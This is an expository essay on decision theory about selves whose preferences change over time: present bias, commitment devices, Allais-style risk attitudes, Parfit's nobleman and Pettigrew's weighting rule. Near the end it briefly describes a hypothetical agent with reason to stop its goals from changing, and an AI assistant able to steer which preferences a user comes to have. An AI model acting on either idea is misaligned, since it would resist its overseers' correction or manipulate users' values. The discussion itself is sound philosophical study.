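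Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, objects that in such models nobody acts as a person who lasts through time. Suppose Leo can save a little every day, at a cost of 10 that day and a benefit of 12 the next. Saving today is worth −1.6 to today's self, but he values saving on each later day at +1.4, so he would rather save today and on at least two later days than never save. But whatever his later selves do, today's self does better by not saving. Each later self will reason the same way, so none of them saves, which puts Leo, like the nobleman, in a prisoner's dilemma with himself.

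Gold argues that each self in the model asks only "What should I do now?", but that a person can also ask "What should I, the person over time, do?" The answer to the second question is to save every day, and today's self can then do his part, as a member of a team does. This is close to resolute choice, the idea that an agent can carry out a plan because she made it. Gold's proposal describes how a resolution could work without a lock or penalty. But a self who asks only the first question will still find that saving today is worth −1.6, so Gold also needs to explain why that self should ask the second.

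### Selves that compete at the same moment

Other economists place the conflict within a single moment. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as both a far-sighted *planner* and a *doer* who cares only about the present. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later developed this into a formal model with one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. As Ericson and Laibson explain it, in each period the long-run self first decides how much effort to put into self-control, which changes what the current short-run self wants. The short-run self then acts.

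In this model, Leo's long-run self may find on Tuesday that making the short-run self do the paperwork takes too much effort. On Monday, the short-run self doesn't resist a contract that forces him to do it on Tuesday, because it doesn't care what happens on Tuesday. So Leo postpones the paperwork and looks for ways to commit himself, as he does in the model with present bias. But here the long-run self always wants the same thing, and it disagrees with the short-run self.

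Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that one self is enough. In their model, a person cares about which options she has as well as which one she takes, because turning down a tempting option is unpleasant. If u(x) is how good an option is apart from temptation, and v(x) is how tempting it is, then a set of options A is worth

W(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

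The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. If a more tempting option is available, resisting it lowers the value of her choice by the difference in temptation. Suppose doing the paperwork has a u of 2 and a v of 0, and resting has a u of 0. The table shows what Leo's options on Tuesday are worth if resting has a v of 1.5 and if it has a v of 3.

| Options on Tuesday | Resting mildly tempting (v = 1.5) | Resting strongly tempting (v = 3) |
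|---|---|---|
| Paperwork only | 2 | 2 |
| Paperwork or rest | 0.5, and he does the paperwork | 0, and he rests |
| Rest only | 0 | 0 |

In both cases Leo would pay to remove the option of resting. If resting is only mildly tempting, he would do the paperwork anyway, and would pay only to avoid the strain of resisting. A person with present bias would never pay in that case, because he values a commitment only if it changes what he does. So in principle we can tell the two models apart by looking for people who pay for restrictions that don't affect their behaviour.

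In this model, Monday's Leo and Tuesday's Leo agree about what he should do with each set of options and about how pleasant it is to have that set. So although a willingness to pay for commitment is evidence of some problem with self-control, it doesn't show that a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

### What people do when offered a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested the demand for commitment with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and randomly assigned them to three groups. Clients in the largest group could open a special account from which they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account. Another group received a similar visit from the bank's marketers, who encouraged them to set goals and save but did not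 offer the special account. A control group received no visit.

The people surveyed also chose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and later in the survey between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were less patient about the immediate choice than about the distant one, which fits present bias, but about 20 per cent were the reverse. Ashraf and colleagues regard most of the answers from that 20 per cent as noise, so some of the answers that fit present bias may be noise too.

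Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 opened an account. Women whose answers were consistent with present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, while the difference for men was small and not statistically significant. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more in the group that received the offer than in the control group. That difference was about four-fifths of what the clients had held at the start.

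Results varied a lot around the average. About half of the new accounts received no deposits after the opening one. The gain over the control group was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the average gain over the group that received only encouragement was not significant. But clients with the offer were about 6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to raise their savings by at least a fifth, a significant difference. So the lock itself seems to have helped some people save, though how much it added on average is uncertain.

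It is also unclear whom the lock restrained. Ashraf and colleagues considered whether some women wanted to keep money away from their husbands or relatives. They found that single women were, if anything, more likely than married ones to open an account, which one would not expect if husbands were the main reason. But *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account. The lock may have worked partly by giving these women more say over the household's money.

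J-PAL (2021), a research centre on poverty, reviewed twelve randomized evaluations of commitment savings products and concluded that they could help poor people save, but that no single design suits everyone. *When Commitment Fails* describes how one such product can do harm. In this experiment, low-income people could open an account with a schedule of regular deposits and choose their own penalty for missing them. The account greatly increased average savings, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems, as Leo did when he misjudged his β.

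*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) casts doubt on whether people who choose commitments generally want to control themselves. In the study, 1,248 members of an American gym chose between 80 dollars with no conditions and 80 dollars paid only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Someone who knows she will always do what she now wants has no reason to take the conditional payment. Yet 64 per cent took it when the condition was at least 8 visits, and 32 per cent when it was at least 16.

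Carrera and colleagues also offered people 80 dollars to go to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, and about half of those who had committed to going more often also committed to going less. It is hard to see how a person could want both as a way of controlling herself. Carrera and colleagues think that many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. Information about their past attendance, and about gym members' tendency to overestimate future visits, made participants more aware of their present bias but less likely to choose a contract for more visits.

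Carrera and colleagues also looked for the conflict by measuring how much gym members valued being paid for each visit. If someone expects to go eight times and has no wish to change her behaviour, a small increase in the payment per visit should be worth about eight times that increase to her. If she would pay more than that, she must also value the payment's effect on her behaviour. By this measure, people valued each extra visit by their later selves at 1.78 dollars on average. So the gym members do seem to have known that they would go less often than they wanted to, but whether they chose a commitment contract was a poor guide to how aware of this they were.

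This weakens the inference from Strotz's salary and the Christmas Clubs. Giving up money to restrict one's later choices may reflect a conflict between earlier and later selves, temptation within one self, pressure from other people, or a mistake. *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024) sets out a plan to find out how often it is a mistake, by asking customers of a food-ordering platform for their meal preferences twice and in three different ways.

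### Whose judgment should count

Suppose that on Monday a bank offers Leo a contract that will force him to do the paperwork on Tuesday. Monday's Leo values the contract at +1.4, and Tuesday's Leo values it at −1.6. Wednesday's Leo gets the benefit of 12 without doing the work. Would the contract make Leo better off?

One cautious answer is to call a change an improvement only if some of a person's selves prefer it and none objects. This works for the viewer with the film coupon. Even on the first Saturday, he would rather be made to wait for the last film, which he then values at 6.5, than see the one he values at 3, and his later selves would agree. But this test doesn't settle whether Leo's contract is an improvement, because his Tuesday self objects.

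O'Donoghue and Rabin think this test is too strict, since it can fail to rank two outcomes even when nearly all of a person's selves agree about them. They prefer the *long-run criterion*, which judges outcomes from the viewpoint of an imagined self who exists before any of the choices, has no decision to make, and weights every later day equally. To this self, Leo's paperwork is worth −10 + 12 = +2, so the contract is good for him.

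Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who live on the income from an estate. The oldest brother controls the money, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. Each head of the family can tie up the money in a trust that his successors cannot change, or spend more on his favourites while he still can. Strotz doubted that an outsider could find any neutral sense in which the family was getting what it wanted. As a practical matter, he would have let people commit themselves as long as the commitment did not start for a couple of years, because he trusted them to judge fairly between two distant dates. But he thought the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

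B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to judge what is better for a person by his choices alone. One option is better for him than another only if he never chooses the second when he could have the first. Leo chooses the paperwork when he decides on Monday and rest when he decides on Tuesday, so by this test neither is better for him. An analyst may set aside a choice, however, if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood his options. George Akerlof's account of procrastination might give a reason to set aside Tuesday's choice, because he treats the extra weight people give to today's costs as a kind of illusion. If he is right, we can ignore that choice and reach the same verdict as the long-run criterion, but we can't if Tuesday's Leo simply cares more about Tuesday. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present focus" to "present bias" because calling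 the behaviour a bias assumes that it is a mistake.

These answers can matter in practice. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contracts for more gym visits lost about $8 to $19 each on average. That estimate uses the long-run criterion, the one most favourable to going to the gym. It is therefore stronger evidence against commitment contracts than the same loss would be under a criterion that gave extra weight to the selves who wanted to stay at home.

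Robert Sugden objects to the search for the consistent preferences a person would have if he made no mistakes, because he sees no reason to think such preferences exist beneath the ones people act on. In his view, a person may want the opportunity to choose whatever he turns out to want at the time, and may accept all of those choices as his own. If Leo plans to do the paperwork and then rests instead, he need not see either decision as an error for someone else to correct.

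This is a persuasive objection to forcing the paperwork on Leo, but the implications of Sugden's view are less clear when Leo himself asks for the contract. He loses an opportunity on Tuesday that he will want to use if the bank sells it to him, and one on Monday if the bank refuses. Applying a rule that favours opportunity still requires deciding which loss is worse.

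## A gambler with a taste for certainty, and plans abandoned after updating

Leo postpones his paperwork because he gives extra weight to whatever day it is. Vera values money the same way every day and updates her beliefs correctly. But her attitude to risk can still lead her to make a plan on Monday and abandon it on Tuesday, after hearing only news that the plan had allowed for.

The French economist Maurice Allais described choices like Vera's in 1953. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets at random. Vera can choose either a sure million dollars or a gamble with three possible outcomes. In a separate choice, she can pick between two gambles, each with a small chance of winning.

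| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Three-way gamble | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| $1 million long shot | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| $5 million long shot | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Like many people, Vera prefers the sure million in the first choice and the $5 million long shot in the second. No one who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. Let nothing be worth 0, and let u(1) and u(5) be the worth of the two prizes. Preferring the sure million means that

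u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5).

Preferring the $5 million long shot means that 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), the opposite of what her other preference implies. The two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option she takes. By the sure-thing principle, those tickets should not affect which option she prefers.

Winning nothing might feel worse to some people if they have just turned down a sure million. For them, the "nothing" in the three-way gamble is a worse outcome than the "nothing" in the long shots, so the two inequalities don't conflict. Vera, however, cares only about the money. As Thoma (2018) points out in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, we can imagine such a person still having these preferences, and it isn't obvious that she is irrational.

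### How Vera weighs a gamble

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a theory that permits preferences like Vera's, called *risk-weighted expected utility*. One way to calculate an ordinary expected utility is to start with the worth of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the probability p of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory replaces p with a weight r(p), which can differ from person to person. A cautious person gives the chance of an improvement less weight than its probability. Suppose that Vera's weights are

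r(p) = p / (3 − 2p),

so that she gives a probability of 0.5 a weight of only 0.25, but gives certainty its full weight of 1. Suppose also that nothing is worth 0 to her, a million dollars 100 and five million 120.

| | Expected utility | Vera's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 100 | 100 |
| Three-way gamble | 0.99 × 100 + 0.10 × 20 = 101 | 0.971 × 100 + 0.036 × 20 = 97.8 |
| $1 million long shot | 0.11 × 100 = 11 | 0.0396 × 100 = 3.96 |
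| $5 million long shot | 0.10 × 120 = 12 | 0.0357 × 120 = 4.29 |

Vera takes the riskier option only when neither option is certain, whereas an expected utility maximizer who valued the prizes as she does would take it both times.

### The same lottery in two stages

Now suppose that the organizers of the second lottery let Vera wait until Tuesday to choose, after they have announced whether the ticket is one of the first 89:

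- If it is (probability 0.89), she gets nothing.
- If it is not (probability 0.11), she chooses between
  - a sure $1 million, and
  - a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100.

On Monday, planning to gamble amounts to choosing the $5 million long shot, which she values at 4.29. Planning to take the sure money amounts to choosing the $1 million long shot, which she values at 3.96. She therefore plans to gamble.

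On Tuesday the organizers announce that the ticket is between 90 and 100. Vera conditionalizes, and her credence that the gamble will pay rises to 0.10 / 0.11 = 10/11. She gives that probability a weight of 10/13, or about 0.77, so she values the gamble at 92.3. She values the sure million at 100, so she takes it.

This is a conflict over the plan, since Monday's plan covered exactly this announcement. Yet both selves rank the outcomes alike and use the same function r. The proof that the patient would follow her best plan relied on dividing the plan's value into separate parts, one for each thing she might learn, but Vera's valuation does not divide this way. On Monday, the risk of drawing ticket 100 made little difference to her because she would probably win nothing under any plan. On Tuesday, that risk alone keeps her from being certain of a million.

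If tickets 1 to 89 paid a million, as in the first pair of options, she would face the same choice on Tuesday and take the sure money, as she had planned. Other people with Allais's pattern of preferences abandon their plan for the first pair instead. For example, someone whose weights are r(p) = p², and who values five million at 200, would gamble on Tuesday in both lotteries, although on Monday she wanted the sure million in the first. Anyone who considers only what lies ahead must choose the same way on Tuesday in both lotteries, so she cannot carry out both of the plans that fit Allais's pattern.

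Monday's Vera needs to protect her plan from her later self, even though the two have the same preferences. The young Russian nobleman had reason to worry that his older self would want the wrong things, but Vera's later self wants money exactly as much as she does and is no more or less cautious. Vera would still abandon the plan even if she could guarantee on Monday that none of her preferences would change overnight. A commitment would protect the plan, and Monday's Vera would give up as much as 4.29 − 3.96, or about 0.33 on her scale, for one.

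She would pay as much to choose before the organizers announce anything, even though waiting would give her free information. Good's theorem does not apply to her, because it assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility.

### Hammond's answer: change the preferences

Hammond's theorem implies that Vera should not have these preferences. Under his requirements, she must choose the same way in both lotteries on Tuesday, because she faces the same options in each. She must also choose the same way on Monday as on Tuesday, because pausing to make an announcement does not change the prizes she can win or their probabilities. She may therefore choose the sure million and the $1 million long shot, or the three-way gamble and the $5 million long shot, but not the combination she prefers.

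Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, objects that the main alternatives to expected utility leave people with plans that they may revise later "even though nothing unforeseen has happened". He compares this to the inconsistency that Strotz found in consumers. To those who think he ignores something important, such as disappointment or the value of keeping a resolution, he replies that anything that ought to affect the choice should count as one of the consequences.

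This flexibility weakens the argument against Vera. Hammond admits that if anything can count as a consequence, the claim that only consequences matter becomes a tautology. The claim rules out Vera's choices only if we agree that, for instance, winning nothing after refusing a sure million is the same consequence as winning nothing after a failed long shot. Vera agrees, since she cares only about the money, but many people who choose as she does may not.

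In an online discussion of Hammond's theorem in August 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that such results show only that we can describe a person's behaviour as if she had a complete ranking of her options, not that she should use one when she deliberates. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help Vera, because her behaviour doesn't fit that description.

Thoma's objection helps the gambler more. Hammond's argument is meant to persuade her that she serves her own ends badly, so it depends on what those ends are. If her end at each moment is to have the best gamble *still open to her*, taking the million on Tuesday fully serves it, and she has no reason to care that Monday's self would have preferred something else. If her end is to have run the best gamble *from the beginning*, she should stick to the plan, and is wrong to judge Tuesday's options by what lies ahead. Hammond's argument requires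 her both to stick to the plan and to judge options by what lies ahead, but neither end supports both requirements. If she has both ends, she has a reason to compromise between them, but still no reason to give up her taste for certainty.

### Paying to avoid a choice

If Vera keeps her preferences and is sophisticated, she knows on Monday that she will take the sure money on Tuesday. If a lawyer offers to bind her to the gamble for a fee worth 0.2 on her scale, she accepts, since 4.29 − 0.2 is more than 3.96.

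| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the lawyer and gamble | −0.2 | 119.8 | −0.2 |
| Pay nothing and gamble | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Whichever ticket comes up, Vera ends up with less money than if she had kept her money and then gambled. Thoma thinks this is a better argument against her than Hammond's, because money is all she wants and the argument doesn't depend on how she feels about risk.

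The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replies that she could not have had more. Since she would have taken the sure money on Tuesday, paying nothing and then gambling was never available to her. Hedden would agree that on Monday she can choose only among Monday's decisions. But she makes the better course unavailable herself by insisting on following Tuesday's preference, and Thoma argues that Seidenfeld still has to explain why rationality requires her to do so.

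Johan Gustafsson argues that the taste for certainty is irrational because someone could exploit it. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* presents this as a way to rebut Allais's objection to expected utility. One of his schemes, adapted to Vera, works like this:

1. Vera holds a contract that depends on a fair coin. Heads gives her the $1 million long shot, and tails gives her the three-way gamble.
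2. After the toss, a trader will offer her a swap for a fee worth 0.2. After heads she can have the $5 million long shot, and after tails the sure million. She prefers the new option in both cases and would pay.
3. Before the toss, the trader offers to go away for a fee worth 0.1.

Before the toss, her chances are 50 per cent for a million, 5 per cent for five million and 45 per cent for nothing, whether she makes both swaps or neither. She therefore sees the swaps as a waste of 0.2, and pays 0.1 to avoid them. This leaves her with the contract she started with and less money, although she could have kept the contract without paying by refusing every offer.

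This scheme doesn't depend on a disputed way of describing the outcomes, and even Buchak accepts that Vera should prefer her contract to the same contract minus a fee. But it assumes that after the toss Vera will consider only future outcomes. If she could stick to a plan to refuse the swaps, she would have no reason to pay the trader.

### Carrying out the plan by resolve

Edward McClennen thought she could. In what he called *resolute choice*, an agent adopts the plan she judges best at the outset and carries it out, even where she would have chosen differently without the plan. A resolute Vera gambles on Tuesday because she decided to on Monday. She pays no lawyer and refuses the trader's swaps.

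According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and David Gauthier defend resolve by judging methods of deliberation rather than single acts. If a person does better by her own standards when she deliberates in a way that respects her plans, it is rational for her to do what that method recommends. In an example of Gregory Kavka's, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking the toxin can gain you nothing. McClennen and Gauthier think you should drink it if you did well to form the plan. Many people find this absurd and count it against their view.

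Gustafsson's objection to resolve is that there is no good account of what happens on Tuesday:

- If Vera still prefers the sure million, all things considered, then she acts irrationally by gambling.
- If her resolution changes her preference, she escapes by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend.
- If it makes her unable to take the million, it is really a commitment, and the original problem did not offer her one.
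- If she now cares about keeping to her plan for its own sake, it is hard to see why. Her reason for making the plan was the gamble that she faced on Monday, and she no longer faces that gamble.

Thoma would dispute the first of these. She argues that if Vera wants only money, her preference for a certain million over a likely five million is just a way of pursuing her ends, not one of the ends themselves, and other ways are just as reasonable. She imagines a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and has to decide whether to give up 40 for an even chance of 100. Neither choice seems to be a mistake. If Vera has the same freedom, gambling on Tuesday against her preference is not irrational, and it can save her the lawyer's fee.

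Not everyone who wants to resist a change of mind can use this defence. Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) discusses someone who plans to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break, but after the first episode prefers to watch a second, and later wishes she had stopped. Her ranking of the outcomes changes during the break, so a policy of resisting is best by the ranking she starts with, but a policy of giving in is best by the one she has after the first episode. Vera ranks outcomes the same way throughout, so she has a stable standard for judging her policies.

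But Thoma's argument also somewhat weakens the case for following Monday's plan. If taking the million is a reasonable way to pursue money, Vera could just as reasonably refuse to pay the lawyer and then take the million, avoiding the sure loss but abandoning the plan. Being resolute would then be rationally permissible but not required.

### Counting risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, took a different view of Tuesday's preference. He thought that someone with Vera's attitude to risk would still care about tickets 1 to 89 after the organizers rule them out, because she has borne the risk of drawing one. In much the same way, a meal she has already eaten may affect what she wants for dessert. Economists had assumed that she would value her options as if those tickets had never existed.

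On this view, Tuesday's Vera still takes into account the 89 per cent chance of winning nothing, even though she now knows that didn't happen. She values gambling at 4.29 and taking the money at 3.96, as she did on Monday, so she gambles. Unlike the resolute chooser, she doesn't need to have made a plan, because she prefers the gamble.

Machina illustrated this with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would again prefer a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and would keep tossing forever. Instead, she gives it to Abigail, because Benjamin has had his chance.

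Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". We can therefore explain the mother's choice without saying that past risks matter in themselves. This reply seems right about the mother, and it means the example doesn't support Vera, because Vera doesn't care how she got her money.

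Some people may value chances for their own sake. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that people who violate the sure-thing principle for this reason need not be dynamically inconsistent. Thoma worries that this view permits too much. If someone may value chances this way, we cannot assume that she will value a larger chance of a good thing more than a smaller one. Similarly, someone who wanted certainty for its own sake might prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble that would leave her better off whatever happened, and we could not say she was serving her ends badly.

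Machina's view also makes the right choice depend awkwardly on the past. Suppose Vera's sister has the same preferences and faces the same choice on Tuesday, but comes to it from the lottery in which tickets 1 to 89 pay a million. On this view, Vera should gamble and her sister should take the sure money, although both face the same prizes with the same chances. The view also leaves unclear which past risks count. Vera has survived many other risks, and if the draw on Tuesday counts, she needs a reason to exclude her drive to the lottery office.

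### Where one gamble ends and the next begins

Buchak defends Vera's way of valuing gambles by arguing that rational people can pursue the same ends with different degrees of caution. Her theory still limits what Vera can rationally prefer: she can prefer one gamble to another only if it gives her a better outcome in at least one possible state of the world. She cannot, for example, accept less money in every state for the sake of certainty. But the theory gives Vera one valuation of the gamble on Monday and another on Tuesday, and does not by itself determine which she should act on.

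*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on an online forum, compares expected utility theory to Euclid's geometry, which turned out to describe the universe less well than geometries that dropped one of his assumptions. Buchak's theory shows that a coherent alternative exists. But Vera has to choose between her plan and her preference, which someone who maximizes expected utility never has to do.

Thoma has raised another problem for Buchak's theory, about people who face many small risks. Suppose Vera can make a hundred separate bets, each with an even chance of gaining 3 units of value or losing 2. She values one bet at −2 + 0.25 × 5 = −0.75, so if she considers them one at a time, she refuses them all. But the gains and losses largely even out over a hundred bets, and she values the whole series at about +35. If her Monday self could sign up for all of them, she would, but each later self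 would want to drop out of the bet she faced.

Buchak meant her theory to vindicate ordinary cautious people, who refuse small bets. But if they ought to consider all the risks they expect to face in their lives, then under the theory most of them should accept these bets. Buchak could avoid this by letting people decide how much of their future to include in a decision. But then Vera could also decide on Tuesday how much of the past to include, and whether she should gamble would depend on that choice.

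## A creature whose goals change at midnight, and how to choose for later selves

Vera abandoned her plan although she wanted money just as much on Tuesday as on Monday. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a simple creature whose goals, unlike Vera's, change completely at midnight. On Monday it tries to create as much art and beauty as possible, and on Tuesday it tries to create joy. Each day it pursues that day's goal rationally.

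Suppose that on Monday the creature starts a mural that will take two days to paint. It knows that on Tuesday it will stop painting and organize a party, so it has reason to hire someone to finish the mural or, better still, to stop the change at midnight if it can. On Tuesday it has no reason to bring Monday's goal back, because that would produce more murals and less joy. But it has reason to prevent the next change, since on Wednesday it will want something else.

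The creature is not reflectively stable, but only a self that is about to lose its goal has a reason to prevent the loss. Christiano thinks it is a matter of semantics whether we call the creature one agent or a sequence of agents. The wording can still affect how we judge Monday's self for keeping its goals from changing, which looks like prudence if there is one agent but more like brainwashing a stranger if there are several.

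The creature switches to a new formula at midnight. Present bias also makes later selves disagree with earlier plans, but Leo used the same formula every day, and only the day it favoured changed.

### Losing a goal and learning about its means

Hedden's nobleman, who gave money to both the left and the right, comes from Parfit's (1973) *Later selves and moral principles*, which describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self.

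Years later the nobleman's ideals do fade, and he asks his wife to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. We make an exception when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked us to withhold, because addiction impairs his judgment, but the older nobleman has no such impairment. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man, and he is no longer there to release her.

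This depends on Parfit's view that a person's survival consists in psychological connections such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These can be strong or weak, and we may describe a life with weak connections as a series of selves, much as we divide a nation's history into periods. On this view the young man could not have secured the gift just by promising it himself, since it is plausible that a person can bind only his present self. His wife's promise avoids this problem. *Parfit and the Russians*, a 1989 reply, argues that the example is more complex than Parfit allows, and that it might be much harder to live in a world that worked this way.

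The nobleman might also change his mind because he has learned something. Suppose he discovers that the peasants would have to sell the land at once to pay a tax, and that a school would help them more. His final goal is still to help the peasants, but he has changed his mind about the means, and his younger self would have agreed if he had known about the tax. If he has instead stopped caring about the peasants, no such fact would have persuaded his younger self.

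The promise he asked for protects the land from a cynical landowner, but it also stops a well-informed socialist from building the school. He would have done better to ask his wife to consent only if he could show her something that would have changed his mind when he was young. She would then have to judge whether his new reasons would have persuaded his younger self, and a cynical landowner might be good at finding reasons that sounded socialist.

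Some philosophers would object that a change of values can be a kind of learning. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, the older man may have discovered that property matters more than he used to think, and perhaps the young man should defer to him, as the patient deferred to her later self. Pettigrew (2018) considers a solution of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* and finds the objectivism it needs implausibly strong. Even if objectivism were true, the young man would need some reason to think that people's values improve with age.

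### Three rules for the nobleman

Suppose that signing the document, compared with not signing, is worth +100 to the young man and −150 to his older self. Assume for now that these numbers are on a common scale and that only his values will change.

Under the *present-aim theory*, which Parfit discussed in his later book *Reasons and Persons*, the rational act is the one that best achieves what the agent wants at the time. The young man should therefore sign, and the older man should try to undo it. The midnight creature follows this rule too. The rule gives each self a clear answer but doesn't settle their conflict, so whichever self can act first or bind the other will win.

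On the *self-interest theory*, a person should do what will be best for him over his whole life. Adams (1989) explains in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* that this concern is neutral about time, at least where the future is concerned, so it rules out the common preference for smaller pleasures sooner over larger ones later. If the nobleman's good consists in getting what he wants at each age, signing is worth 100 − 150 = −50, and he should not sign. If it consists in comfort, he has even more reason to keep the land.

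This rule could give him the same advice at every age. But the young man wanted the land to go to the peasants, not to benefit himself, and it seems strange to tell him to ignore this desire because he will one day lose it. Parfit also argued that the theory is unstable, because it lets a person favour himself over other people but not his present self over his future ones. He thought that if it can matter who has a desire, it can also matter when they have it. Adams finds Parfit's arguments about time much less persuasive than his other objections to the theory.

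Pettigrew's own rule lies between the two. He came to the problem after spending more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued. He proposes that a person should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. As Pettigrew defines the rule, the agent uses his current credences together with a weighted average of the utilities of his past, present and future selves. If P is his present credence function, and wₖ is the weight he gives to the self k with utility function uₖ, then the value of an act a is

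V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × Σₖ wₖuₖ(a, s),

where s ranges over the possible states of the world and the weights add up to 1.

Only two selves matter in the nobleman's case. If the young man gives himself a weight of w and his older self a weight of 1 − w, signing is worth 100w − 150(1 − w), which is positive when w is above 0.6. At a weight of 0.7, signing is worth 70 − 45 = 25, so he should sign.

Whether the older man will want to revoke the document depends on whether the weights stay the same. If he also gives 0.7 to the young man's values, he too puts the gift at +25 and leaves the document alone. Like the patient awaiting her test, he then has a fixed way of valuing outcomes, so his selves will agree on a plan if he updates in the ordinary way. But if each self gives 0.7 to whoever he is at the time, the older man values the gift at 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 150 = −75 and will want to revoke the document,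 so the rule may only soften the conflict between his selves. Pettigrew discusses this instability at length and denies that being open to exploitation over time shows that a person is irrational.

It is also hard to know what the weights should be. If they follow Parfit's psychological connections, a young man who regards his ideals as essential to him could give the older man almost no weight, which brings him back to the present-aim theory. In Pettigrew's modern version of the case, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, although he expects that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money.

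The rule also requires measuring both selves' gains and losses on a common scale, which is difficult. If the older man's loss were 300 instead of 150, signing would be worth 70 − 90 = −20 at the same weights, so the young man should not sign. He can't settle the size of the loss by asking how strongly each self feels, unless strength of feeling means the same thing for both. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of comparing them. This seems a more serious problem for the rule than the choice of weights, because a person can decide how much to care about his later self but not how much that self will lose.

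### Choices that make the chooser

The nobleman expects his ideals to fade whether he signs or not. In other cases, the choice itself changes the person's values. One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or join the police. Conservation work offers more autonomy, which suits her present values. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now.

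The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices that transform a person in this way *big decisions*, and doubted that the usual standards of rational choice apply to them. The earlier and later selves have different values, and neither has obvious authority over the other. L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know what being a parent will be like before they have a child, and so cannot know how much they will value it. If so, they have no utilities for parenthood to put into Pettigrew's formula.

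Pettigrew replies that the chooser can treat her future utilities as one more uncertainty and assign credences to the values she might come to have, perhaps from what has happened to her friends. Paul objects that someone who makes such a choice mainly on other people's testimony is not choosing authentically. That may be a good reason to dislike the method, but it doesn't show that the method gives the wrong answer.

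These doubts are less troubling for the nobleman than for Aneri. He has probably met middle-aged landowners, so he has some idea of what he may become, and signing the document does not create the later self who will object to it. But Ullmann-Margalit's question about authority remains, because one of the selves whose authority is in dispute would have to set Pettigrew's weights.

A later self may be a poor judge of a choice, even though she will have lived with the result. Pettigrew gives the case of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Yet if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she did not wait. She can foresee this gladness, but it seems a poor reason not to wait. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry,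 raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, about policies that steer people's choices. A person may approve of having been steered only because the steering changed her values.

### Helping people whose preferences change

An AI assistant may face the nobleman's problem on someone else's behalf, and may also be able to influence which later self comes about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by extending the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of choice over time. The standard model has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes whatever affects how she evaluates things. An action can now change both the world and the person:

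T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can be good according to one and bad according to another. The problem is called *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

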